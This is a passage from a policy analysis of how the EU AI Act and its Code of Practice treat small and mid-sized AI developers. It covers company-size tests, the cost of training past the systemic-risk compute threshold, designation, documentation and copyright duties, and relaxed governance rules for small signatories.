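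Black Forest Labs, a German image-model developer that signed the Code, had roughly 50 staff in late 2025. That December it raised $300 million, which put its assets far above €43 million, so it could count as an SME only if its annual turnover did not exceed €50 million. Meta had reportedly agreed to pay it $140 million over two years, and that contract alone could take its turnover past the limit. After two years above the limit, it would be an SMC despite its small staff.

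Mistral AI, the French developer, had several hundred staff by 2025, too many for an SME. In September 2025, the chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of the company, well below the 25% threshold, in a €1.7 billion funding round. After the round, Mistral's assets were far over the SMC ceiling, so it could qualify as an SMC only if it had fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover.

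In early 2026 Mistral's chief executive reported annualised revenue of more than $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so Mistral's actual sales in 2025 may have stayed under the ceiling, and it could have qualified as an SMC on its 2025 accounts. If its sales in 2026 and 2027 both exceed €150 million, it would lose that status when it closes its 2027 accounts.

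DeepSeek is the hardest of the five to classify. The Chinese developer reportedly had fewer than 200 staff in early 2025, but it was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund business that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. If High-Flyer holds a majority of the votes, the two are linked and DeepSeek has to add all of High-Flyer's figures to its own. The SMC exception for investment funds would not obviously help, because it requires a plan to sell the stake.

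According to some reports, Liang controlled DeepSeek personally, through holding companies. Two businesses under one person's control are linked only if they work in the same market or in adjacent ones, where one market directly supplies the other. Managing investments and developing AI models look like separate markets, but High-Flyer also built computing clusters that DeepSeek used, which might make the markets adjacent. Even if the two companies are linked, DeepSeek loses its SME status only if their combined figures exceed the limits, and no published accounts settle whether they do.

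### What the tests leave out

Both tests measure staff and sales reasonably well. The balance sheet matters only when sales are high, so cash doesn't count for a developer without a product. Backing from large companies doesn't count either, as long as each holds less than 25% of the developer.

The size tests don't measure computing power, which decides whether a model is presumed to have systemic risk. Chips that a developer buys appear on its balance sheet, but computing time rented from a cloud provider is usually an expense, which counts towards neither financial ceiling. Two companies with 60 staff each and no sales are therefore the same size under the tests, even if one trains its models on a few desktop machines and the other rents a data centre.

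The European Commission justifies special treatment for SMEs partly because they struggle to raise money and may lack the resources to comply with regulation. A company with €1.5 billion has no trouble raising money and can pay for lawyers, outside testers and a security firm, so counting it as an SME fits poorly with the purpose of the definition.

A company with only 60 people still needs some of them to know the model well enough to answer the AI Office's questions. Headcount is a fair guide to how much of a burden forms and meetings will be, but a much worse guide to whether a company can afford a thorough safety evaluation or good security, which depend mainly on money and computing time.

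## How a small company can come to provide a systemic-risk model

A company with 60 staff can become the provider of a systemic-risk model by training one, by heavily modifying another company's model, or by offering a model that the European Commission designates as posing systemic risk. In a few situations, it can take on a provider's duties without training anything. Training a new model is the most likely route for a well-funded start-up, and it costs less than one might expect from the term "systemic risk".

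### Training past 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for the computation used in training. A provider multiplies the number of chips it used, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. One worked example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that the chips achieve half of it, or about 4.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. A more cautious estimate is 4 × 10^14, or 40% of the peak.

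At that speed, 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the bill is about $14 million. A company with 4,000 chips would need about ten weeks.

Figures from real models suggest that these assumptions are about right. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its December 2024 model, and also priced them at $2 each. V3's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test scores that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That would cost about $50 million at the same rate, and Anthropic's chief executive has put the actual cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

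Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the peak speed of the H100, and an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using newer chips or 8-bit numbers reduces the chip-hours needed to reach the threshold. The $2 hourly rent is an assumed round number, and actual rents depend on the chip, the length of the contract and demand. The same 6.9 million chip-hours would cost about $28 million at $4 an hour and about $10 million at $1.50.

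The $14 million covers only the computing that ends up in the model, not salaries, data, failed runs or the small experiments that precede a large run. The whole project could easily cost several times as much. Even at five times the price, or $70 million, it would take only about a twentieth of the €1.5 billion held by the 60-person company described earlier.

Small companies have already trained models on this scale. Inflection, an American start-up that had roughly 70 staff in early 2024, reported using about 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large, which Mistral released in February 2024, when the company was less than a year old.

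### What counts towards the threshold

The threshold applies to cumulative computation, so a provider has to count the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, abandoned experiments, and research that only added to its staff's knowledge.

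Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and then by six gives an estimate of training compute for many language models. By this formula, a model with 47 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens would just cross the threshold of 10^25. Two much smaller models in the Commission's examples used 36 trillion tokens, so a company can reach the threshold by training a medium-sized model for a long time.

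A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a start-up releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the start-up has a systemic-risk model.

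### Modifying another company's model

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model do not become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original model.

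If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed amount applies instead. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table shows how the test works in four cases.

| Original model | Limit for modification | Modification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | The company does not become a provider |
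| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | The company provides a systemic-risk model |
| Systemic-risk model, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | The company provides a systemic-risk model |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | The company is a provider, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold |

The guidelines do not discuss the last case, in which neither company crosses the threshold alone. But a developer that starts from existing weights has to count the computation used to produce them toward its total, which suggests this result.

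Modifying an existing model is rarely the cheaper way to become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download. Modifying it with a third of that compute would cost about $18 million at the rates above, more than training a new model up to the threshold. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test at the time and called it "primarily forward-looking".

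Much smaller modifications can reach the fallback limit, which applies when the original model's training computation is unknown. Training Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, so a modification of a model that size would cost over $200 million before it reached a third of the original computation. If the company could not estimate the original figure, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost less than $5 million. A company planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer how much computation it used.

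The one-third test can miss modifications that significantly change a model's systemic risk, which is one of the Commission's own criteria. A developer can remove much of an open model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation, far less than one third, and this might make the model considerably more dangerous. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that developer as a provider, but the developer would have little warning.

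A company that modifies an ordinary model enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines contain no such limit for systemic-risk models. A company that makes so large a change to one of these must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55 itself, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects.

### Becoming the provider of a model somebody else trained

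If a small company releases a model that a contractor trained for it, the company is responsible for the provider's duties. When universities and companies build a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, and it may be the smallest member.

A product developer can also become subject to a provider's duties. Suppose an American laboratory clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a ten-person company builds the model into an app and sells it in Germany anyway. Under the guidelines, the ten-person company is the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the company must evaluate and secure it without having seen how it was trained. The company may also have broken the laboratory's licence.

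A company can also place a model on the EU market without releasing it publicly. The Commission considers a model placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. A start-up that kept its model private but used it to produce reports for European clients might therefore be a provider.

These interpretations are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

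### Capable models below the threshold

Training computation is a reasonable guide to capability among models built in similar ways at about the same time, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Epoch AI tested how well a model's computation can be inferred from its benchmark scores, and its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model trained with more than four times its actual computation.

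Distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a larger "parent" model without repeating the parent's training. The developer trains the small model on the parent's outputs. The provider must count the computation used to generate private training data, but it need not count the computation used to train the parent.

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by a parent model with a trillion parameters. Training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 3.8 × 10^24 is well below the threshold, even if the parent's developer used a hundred times as much compute to train the parent. If the company had started from the parent's weights instead of its outputs, it would have had to count the parent's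 training compute as well.

OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, did well on difficult mathematics and coding problems when OpenAI released them, although Epoch AI judged from their size that they were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning and more efficient computing made the threshold out of date before the rules took proper effect. It also criticises the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because large-scale manipulation or discrimination can come from a weaker model that many institutions use. This objection is fair for harms that depend on a model's reach, but less convincing for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, where the model's abilities matter most.

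### Designation by the Commission

Designation is the Act's answer to capable models below the threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
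- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users

The list does not include the provider's staff or turnover. A start-up whose model became popular could meet the usage criteria as easily as a large company. However, high usage alone may not make a model's impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

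The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If that fails, it must wait another six months before asking again. A small company that relied on staying below 10^25 could therefore have to carry out full safety evaluations at short notice and be unable to request a reassessment for six months.

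This is still a fairly remote prospect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission appointed the scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, only in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the panel has contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and was still defining its first projects in November. The Commission can use Annex XIII without more detailed rules, but a company near the frontier has little guidance on when the Commission will do so.

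### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A provider can often tell before training begins that its model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, because it has to book the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects it to estimate the total computing power before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it has to keep monitoring its use of computing power throughout the model's development.

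The notification must state the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain the calculation. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. A company that close to the threshold would be wise to keep its calculations because, according to Mätzler, the AI Office's first information requests indicate that it expects providers to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk.

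Outsiders can rarely check these figures. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from November 2026 whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation. The cloud provider's invoices would be an obvious first thing to check for a start-up that rents its chips.

A provider can contest the classification in its notification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it presents no systemic risk despite matching them. The provider has the burden of proof, and the guidelines advise it to submit benchmark results or forecasts along with details of the model's design and training data.

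The first argument becomes easier to make as the leading models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used almost 40 times as much computation as a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that trained such a model by ordinary methods in late 2026 would probably be well behind the leaders and have a good case. If it had used distillation or unusually efficient methods, the model might score too well on benchmarks for the argument to succeed.

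The second argument is harder to make because the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for saying that a model presents no systemic risk. Safeguards help a provider comply with Article 55 but do not exempt it. Neither argument depends on the company's size, so a shortage of staff or money does not help.

The duties also continue to apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the provider has been subject to Article 55 since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider has a right to see the file and respond to a draft rejection, but the guidelines set no deadline for a decision. A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must finish its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least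 two weeks before release. Even a small company with a strong case may therefore have to do much of the work before the Commission decides.

Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example after further training, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

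### How many models cross the threshold

In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates suggesting hundreds within a few years.

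The chairs assumed that there would be few providers, whereas the estimates are of the number of models. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Only 12 developers, including Inflection and Mistral, made the 33, and not all of them sell in the EU, so the chairs' assumption was still reasonable at that point. It will fail if many new developers cross the threshold, which is likely when doing so costs $14 million.

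Forecasts count different things, but all show rapid growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These figures probably understate the total, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. Its central projection for 2030 is over 200. At least as many models must exceed 10^25, so the present threshold now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier.

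The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest it, consider measures other than computation, and state publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without amending the AI Act itself. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must do so when technological developments make it necessary.

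By the spring of 2026, the Commission had taken only tentative steps toward updating the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 51, and there is no sign of a later decision to change the threshold.

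Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help many small companies, since reaching it would cost about $140 million at the rates used above. It would not exclude the 60-person company with €1.5 billion, which could still afford that much computing. More models that were distilled or trained efficiently would also fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one at a time.

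## Simplified documentation, copyright and training-data duties

Article 53 places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not the model has systemic risk. Recital 109 encourages simpler compliance for SMEs, but they have gained little from it. They fill in the same documentation form as large companies, and the Copyright chapter allows for provider size in only one recital. They can, however, publish a shorter list of the websites they scraped. The exemptions that remove whole duties depend on the model's licence or purpose, so large companies can use them too.

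### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the two documentation duties in a single form. Signatories can instead use their own document if it contains the same information.

The form starts with basic facts such as the model's name, release dates, licence and intended uses. The signatory then describes how it trained the model, why it made its main design choices, where the data came from, and how it looked for illegal content and bias. The last fields cover computation and energy use.

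Most of the descriptive fields in the *Model Documentation Form* have a recommended length, from 20 words for the model's architecture to 400 for the training process. These lengths total about 3,000 words. There is no shorter version for SMEs or SMCs. A shorter version would still have to cover the minimum contents set by Annexes XI and XII of the Act, but providers could give less detail under the same headings.

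Companies that rent their chips, as many small developers do, may not get the information they need from their cloud provider to estimate the energy used in training. In that case, they can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. This option is open to large companies too.

Different readers receive different parts of the form, sometimes with different precision:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
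|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Broad range | Broad range |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| How the provider cleaned and processed data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | Yes |

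Signatories should offer downstream companies their part of the form without waiting for a request. Regulators receive their part only on request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Regulators must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what they strictly need. The public has no right to see the form, although the chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

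Signatories must also keep the documentation up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's release. If a downstream company needs more information, signatories have 14 days to provide it, except in exceptional circumstances. For a company of five people, these continuing duties could be more of a burden than the form itself, and the chapter does not relax them for small providers. Its only recital on proportionality covers companies of any size that modify somebody else's model, which have to document only the modification.

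The form has no field for test results, although Article 53(1)(a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation. A small company that completes the form would be wise to also keep its test results.

### The Copyright chapter

A signatory of the Copyright chapter writes its copyright policy in a single document and makes specific people responsible for it. Its web crawlers must not bypass paywalls or crawl sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone, and other widely adopted machine-readable notices. The signatory must take steps to prevent its model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

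The Code of Practice allows for provider size in a recital, reproduced on Zacherl's unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (2025). Under this recital, commitments that "require proportionate measures" should be "commensurate and proportionate to the size of providers", with due account of the interests of SMEs, including start-ups. The recital does not name SMCs, but its general reference to size should cover them.

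Only one measure in the chapter uses the word "proportionate", requiring "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output. For example, a large company might compare every answer its model gives with an index of the training data. A company of 15 people might instead remove duplicate documents before training, which makes word-for-word copying less likely, and test a sample of prompts before release. The small company still needs a safeguard that works, and its crawlers must obey robots.txt like everyone else's.

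A looser reading would also cover measures that require "appropriate" steps or a response "within a reasonable time". A small company might then get a few more weeks to answer a complaint. The recital's wording neither rules this out nor clearly supports it.

The March 2025 draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), was more lenient. It would have made compliance with all the copyright commitments proportionate to providers' "size and capacities", and it required only "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy sites and "best efforts" to follow notices other than robots.txt. The final version omits the "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" qualifications, which makes it stricter for a small company that runs its own crawler.

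The final version of the Code drops a commitment for companies that train on data scraped by others. Under the draft, they would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt. Copyright law still applies to the data, and following the Code does not prove compliance with that law, so a rightsholder can sue a signatory of any size.

### The public summary of training data

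The fourth duty in Article 53 is to publish a summary of the training data. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), even if they have not signed the Code. The summary has to be on the provider's website by the time the model reaches the EU market. A provider that later trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

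The level of detail required depends on the source of the data. For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider only has to state that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or other kinds of content. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. For websites it scraped itself, it must name its crawlers, give the dates of scraping, describe the kinds of site and list the most important domains.

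Only the domain list has a separate rule for SMEs. Providers rank domains by the amount of content they took from each and normally list the top 10%. An SME lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The European Commission repeats this rule in its FAQ.

A company that scraped 200,000 domains would normally have to list 20,000 of them. An SME would have to list only 1,000, or 0.5%, because 5% would be 10,000, which is over the 1,000-domain limit.

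| Domains scraped | Normal list | SME list | Share of domains the SME lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |

The 1,000 domains are the largest sources, so they may account for much more than 0.5% of the scraped content. Owners of medium-sized sites lose the most information. For example, a regional newspaper ranked 5,000th would appear on a large company's list but not on an SME's.

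The European Commission says the lower quota keeps the burden on SMEs proportionate, but the quota probably saves them little work. A company that uses content from 200,000 domains has to measure all of them to find the largest 1,000, and listing the largest 20,000 instead would take little extra effort. The SME mainly gains confidentiality, and perhaps receives fewer complaints from rightsholders who find their sites on the list.

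Small mid-caps (SMCs) do not benefit from the relief for SMEs in the training-data summary template. An SMC with 300 staff that scraped 200,000 domains has to list 20,000 of them. The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, a year before the 2026 amendment extended some of the Act's relief to SMCs. The Commission could include SMCs by revising the template, without new legislation.

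But the 60-person company with €1.5 billion in cash would be an SME and could use the shorter list even for a systemic-risk model. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data*, a presentation from January 2025, would have ruled this out, because it applied the SME quota "unless the model is with systemic risks". The final template has no such exception, and the notice does not explain why. The change matters little for safety, since a list of websites is poor evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It matters more to rightsholders, who would get a shorter list even though a company that can afford to train such a model can also afford to publish a longer one.

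Neither quota applies to ready-made public datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A provider that trains on a Common Crawl snapshot must name the dataset if it is above the 3% threshold, but does not have to list the domains in it. A small developer that never runs its own crawler therefore has no domains to list.

The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list. This is voluntary for companies of every size. In the example, the SME would leave 199,000 domains off its list and a larger company 180,000. Answering individual requests could easily take the SME more time than publishing a longer list.

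### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) saves a small company far more paperwork than any of the SME rules, because it removes both documentation duties. The company must still have a copyright policy and summarize its training data, because a model's weights reveal little about the data used to train it.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the conditions strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Narrow restrictions to prevent serious harm are acceptable if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

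A provider can sell optional support or premium extras, but it loses the exemption if customers have to buy support to make the model work, or if the model is available only on the provider's own paid website. The one exception based on size is that sales between microenterprises do not count as making money from the model. A nine-person company could therefore charge another microenterprise for its model and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it charged a bank.

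The exemption ends if the model is classed as posing systemic risk, because publishing the weights makes a model more transparent but does not make it less dangerous.

A small company could be caught unprepared if it releases an open model without completing the documentation and later training takes the model past 10^25 operations. The company would then have to document how it selected its data and why it made its main design choices, perhaps a year after the staff who made them have left. Keeping notes from the start would avoid most of this problem.

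### Research and non-professional use

The exclusions for pure scientific research and for people who develop models non-commercially go further, removing even the need for a copyright policy or a training summary.

Unlike the open-source exemption, the research exclusion has no exception for systemic risk. A university could in principle train a model using more than 10^25 operations purely for research and have no duties under Article 55. If a spin-off then sold access to the model in the EU, the exclusion would no longer apply. A free model can also be commercial, since a start-up may release one to attract customers.

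A company that publishes its model's weights under a research-only licence may qualify for neither the open-source exemption nor the research exclusion. The licence is too restrictive to count as open-source, and the research exclusion depends on why the company developed the model, not on what others may do with it. If the company also sells the model, it must meet all four duties in Article 53.

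### Rightsholders and small developers

In the AI Office's 2024 consultation, rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted providers to disclose every work they had used. Providers opposed publishing individual works, web addresses or the exact mix of their data. The template is a compromise that requires a list of domains but not of works. A photographer can see that a company scraped a large photo-sharing site, but not whether it used her pictures. If her pictures are only on her own small website, she probably has to ask the company whether it used them.

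DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Models* notes that rightsholders and model providers also found it hard to agree on the Copyright chapter, in a drafting process with more than 1,400 participants.

It is harder to judge how small developers experience these duties. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) reports that ACT members found the high-risk rules disproportionate, but those rules impose a different set of duties. Some small companies have signed the Code, but this is weak evidence that they find it manageable, because they would have the same legal duties if they had not signed.

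There is a good case for a shorter documentation form for SMEs whose models do not have systemic risk. Much of the work is the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand, and regulators can request more detail. The case for the shorter domain list is weaker, because the list leaves out information that rightsholders want and saves small companies little work.

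## What the Safety and Security chapter relaxes for small providers

Small signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter can write less detailed Model Reports and combine some jobs that a large company has to keep separate. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluators, although it does not have to provide any. They must do the same safety work as large signatories, such as testing the model, deciding whether its risks are acceptable and protecting it from theft.

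The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, contains seven passages on SMEs and SMCs. One is a recital, one concerns Model Reports, three concern management roles and two concern help from the AI Office. All seven treat SMEs and SMCs alike, so a company with 700 staff and €150 million in sales gets the same relief as one with nine staff and no sales. The training-data template, by contrast, has a shorter list only for SMEs.

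The chapter's glossary does not define SME or SMC, but it adopts the AI Act's definition of any term that appears in Article 3, and that article has defined both since July 2026. The Act's limits on staff, turnover and assets should therefore now also apply to the Code, although nobody has amended the Code.

### Recital (h) and the missing exemptions

Under recital (h) in the official version of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), simplified compliance for SMEs and SMCs "should be possible as proportionate". The only example given is that they "may be exempted from some reporting commitments", with a citation to Article 56(5) of the Act. Exempt companies can still follow those commitments voluntarily.

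None of the chapter's ten commitments contains such an exemption, and the recital does not name anyone who could grant one. A small company cannot exempt itself, because by signing it accepts the commitments as they stand. The recital also refers to companies that "are exempted", which implies that somebody else decides.

The AI Office could publish a list of reports that small signatories may skip, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. It could also informally agree with one company that a report isn't needed, or decide not to pursue a missing one, but that company would then depend on the AI Office not changing its mind. Writing the exemption into one of the Code's measures would give small companies more certainty, though the Commission would have to assess whether the revised Code was still adequate.

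The Act also limits what an exemption could cover. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk. Neither the Code nor the AI Office's guidance can remove those duties. An exemption could more easily cover reporting that only the Code requires, such as regular updates to a Model Report. Until the AI Office or a revised Code grants an exemption in writing, a small signatory should assume that it must submit every report the chapter requires.

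### Less detail in Model Reports

The chapter's only concession on reporting is in Commitment 7, which allows SMEs and SMCs to reduce the level of detail in a Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".

A full report is long. In it, the signatory describes how it developed the model, how people use it, and which instructions the model should refuse. The signatory justifies its decision to release the model and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. It provides all relevant test results, explains how it ran and scored each test, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The report also covers safeguards and their weaknesses, security, available reports from outside evaluators, and the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

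A small company can give less detail but still has to cover every heading. It could describe its training method in one page instead of five, or summarise the assumptions behind a risk estimate, but it could not leave out the estimate or its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It is less clear whether the company could send only two samples from each test, because "at least five" is a fixed minimum. Sending fewer would save very little work, since the company already has the outputs of any test it has run.

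The 60-person company counts as an SME despite its €1.5 billion in cash, but under Commitment 7 it also needs a constraint that makes the shorter report "necessary". It may well have only a few people who understand the model well enough to write about it. But it can afford to hire more, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why it hadn't.

Even a company with a good case for simplified compliance may save less work than it expects. Measure 10.1 requires every signatory to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and to give these documents to the AI Office on request. A small company that shortens its account of an evaluation in the Model Report therefore still has to write the longer account for its records. It mainly saves the effort of turning those records into a polished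 explanation.

Small companies get no extra time either. The Model Report is due by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days from any signatory it considers to be acting in good faith, but the signatory must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that materially change the wider risks.

The rule on updates may be harder on small companies. A signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for each of its own most capable models on the market. A large company can stop these updates for older models as better ones replace them, but a start-up with a single model has to continue, because that model is always its most capable one, even if it is far behind its competitors' models.

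Exceptions apply to a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a company that will release a more capable model within a month, and similarly safe or safer models. A start-up that keeps improving its only model could not use the first exception and would have to repeat the risk assessment as well as update the report.

### Fewer separate jobs in managing risk

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk between the people who run a company and those who supervise them, usually its board. In a large company, the standard arrangement works as follows:

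- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives in charge of activities that create the risk, such as research and product development, are responsible for managing it.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the board whether the whole system is adequate, with the support of an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

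SMEs and SMCs can simplify three of these arrangements. A single board member can take main responsibility for oversight, so the company needs no risk committee. The board can periodically review risk management itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its Framework, so the company needs no internal audit function. The company must still have an executive who monitors risk, but that person can also run research or product development.

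The chapter permits this last combination only by implication. It requires small signatories to have "at least one individual" among the executives to support and monitor risk management, and does not repeat the ban on combining roles. Large signatories already need at least one such person, so the sentence for small signatories would add nothing if the ban still applied to them. The natural reading is that it replaces the ban.

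This is probably the most important concession in the chapter. Suppose the head of research at the 60-person company wants to release a model in March, and a test in February gives a worrying result. At a large company, an executive with no responsibility for the launch would check whether the research team had taken the result seriously. At the small company, the head of research could be the one who does that check. The board would then be the first independent check, and it would get most of its information from the executives it was checking.

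The board should still be somewhat independent of the executives. The glossary distinguishes a company's executive function from its supervisory function, and allows different people within one body to perform the two. A founder who makes every executive decision and approves them all as the only director would not fit that description well.

Under the measure, a signatory that adopts all of these arrangements is presumed to comply, but it can also comply with another structure that suits its governance and complexity. The second option could help a company that outgrows the relief. If the 60-person company had sales of €200 million for two years, it would no longer be an SMC. It could then argue that an internal audit department makes little sense for 60 people, but it would have to show that its own structure was good enough.

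The safe harbour also requires the arrangements to be appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models, so a small company with an unusually dangerous model might need more than one director and one part-time monitor. Under Measure 8.2, which has no lower standard for small companies, the board must also ensure that the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved.

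### Help with outside evaluators

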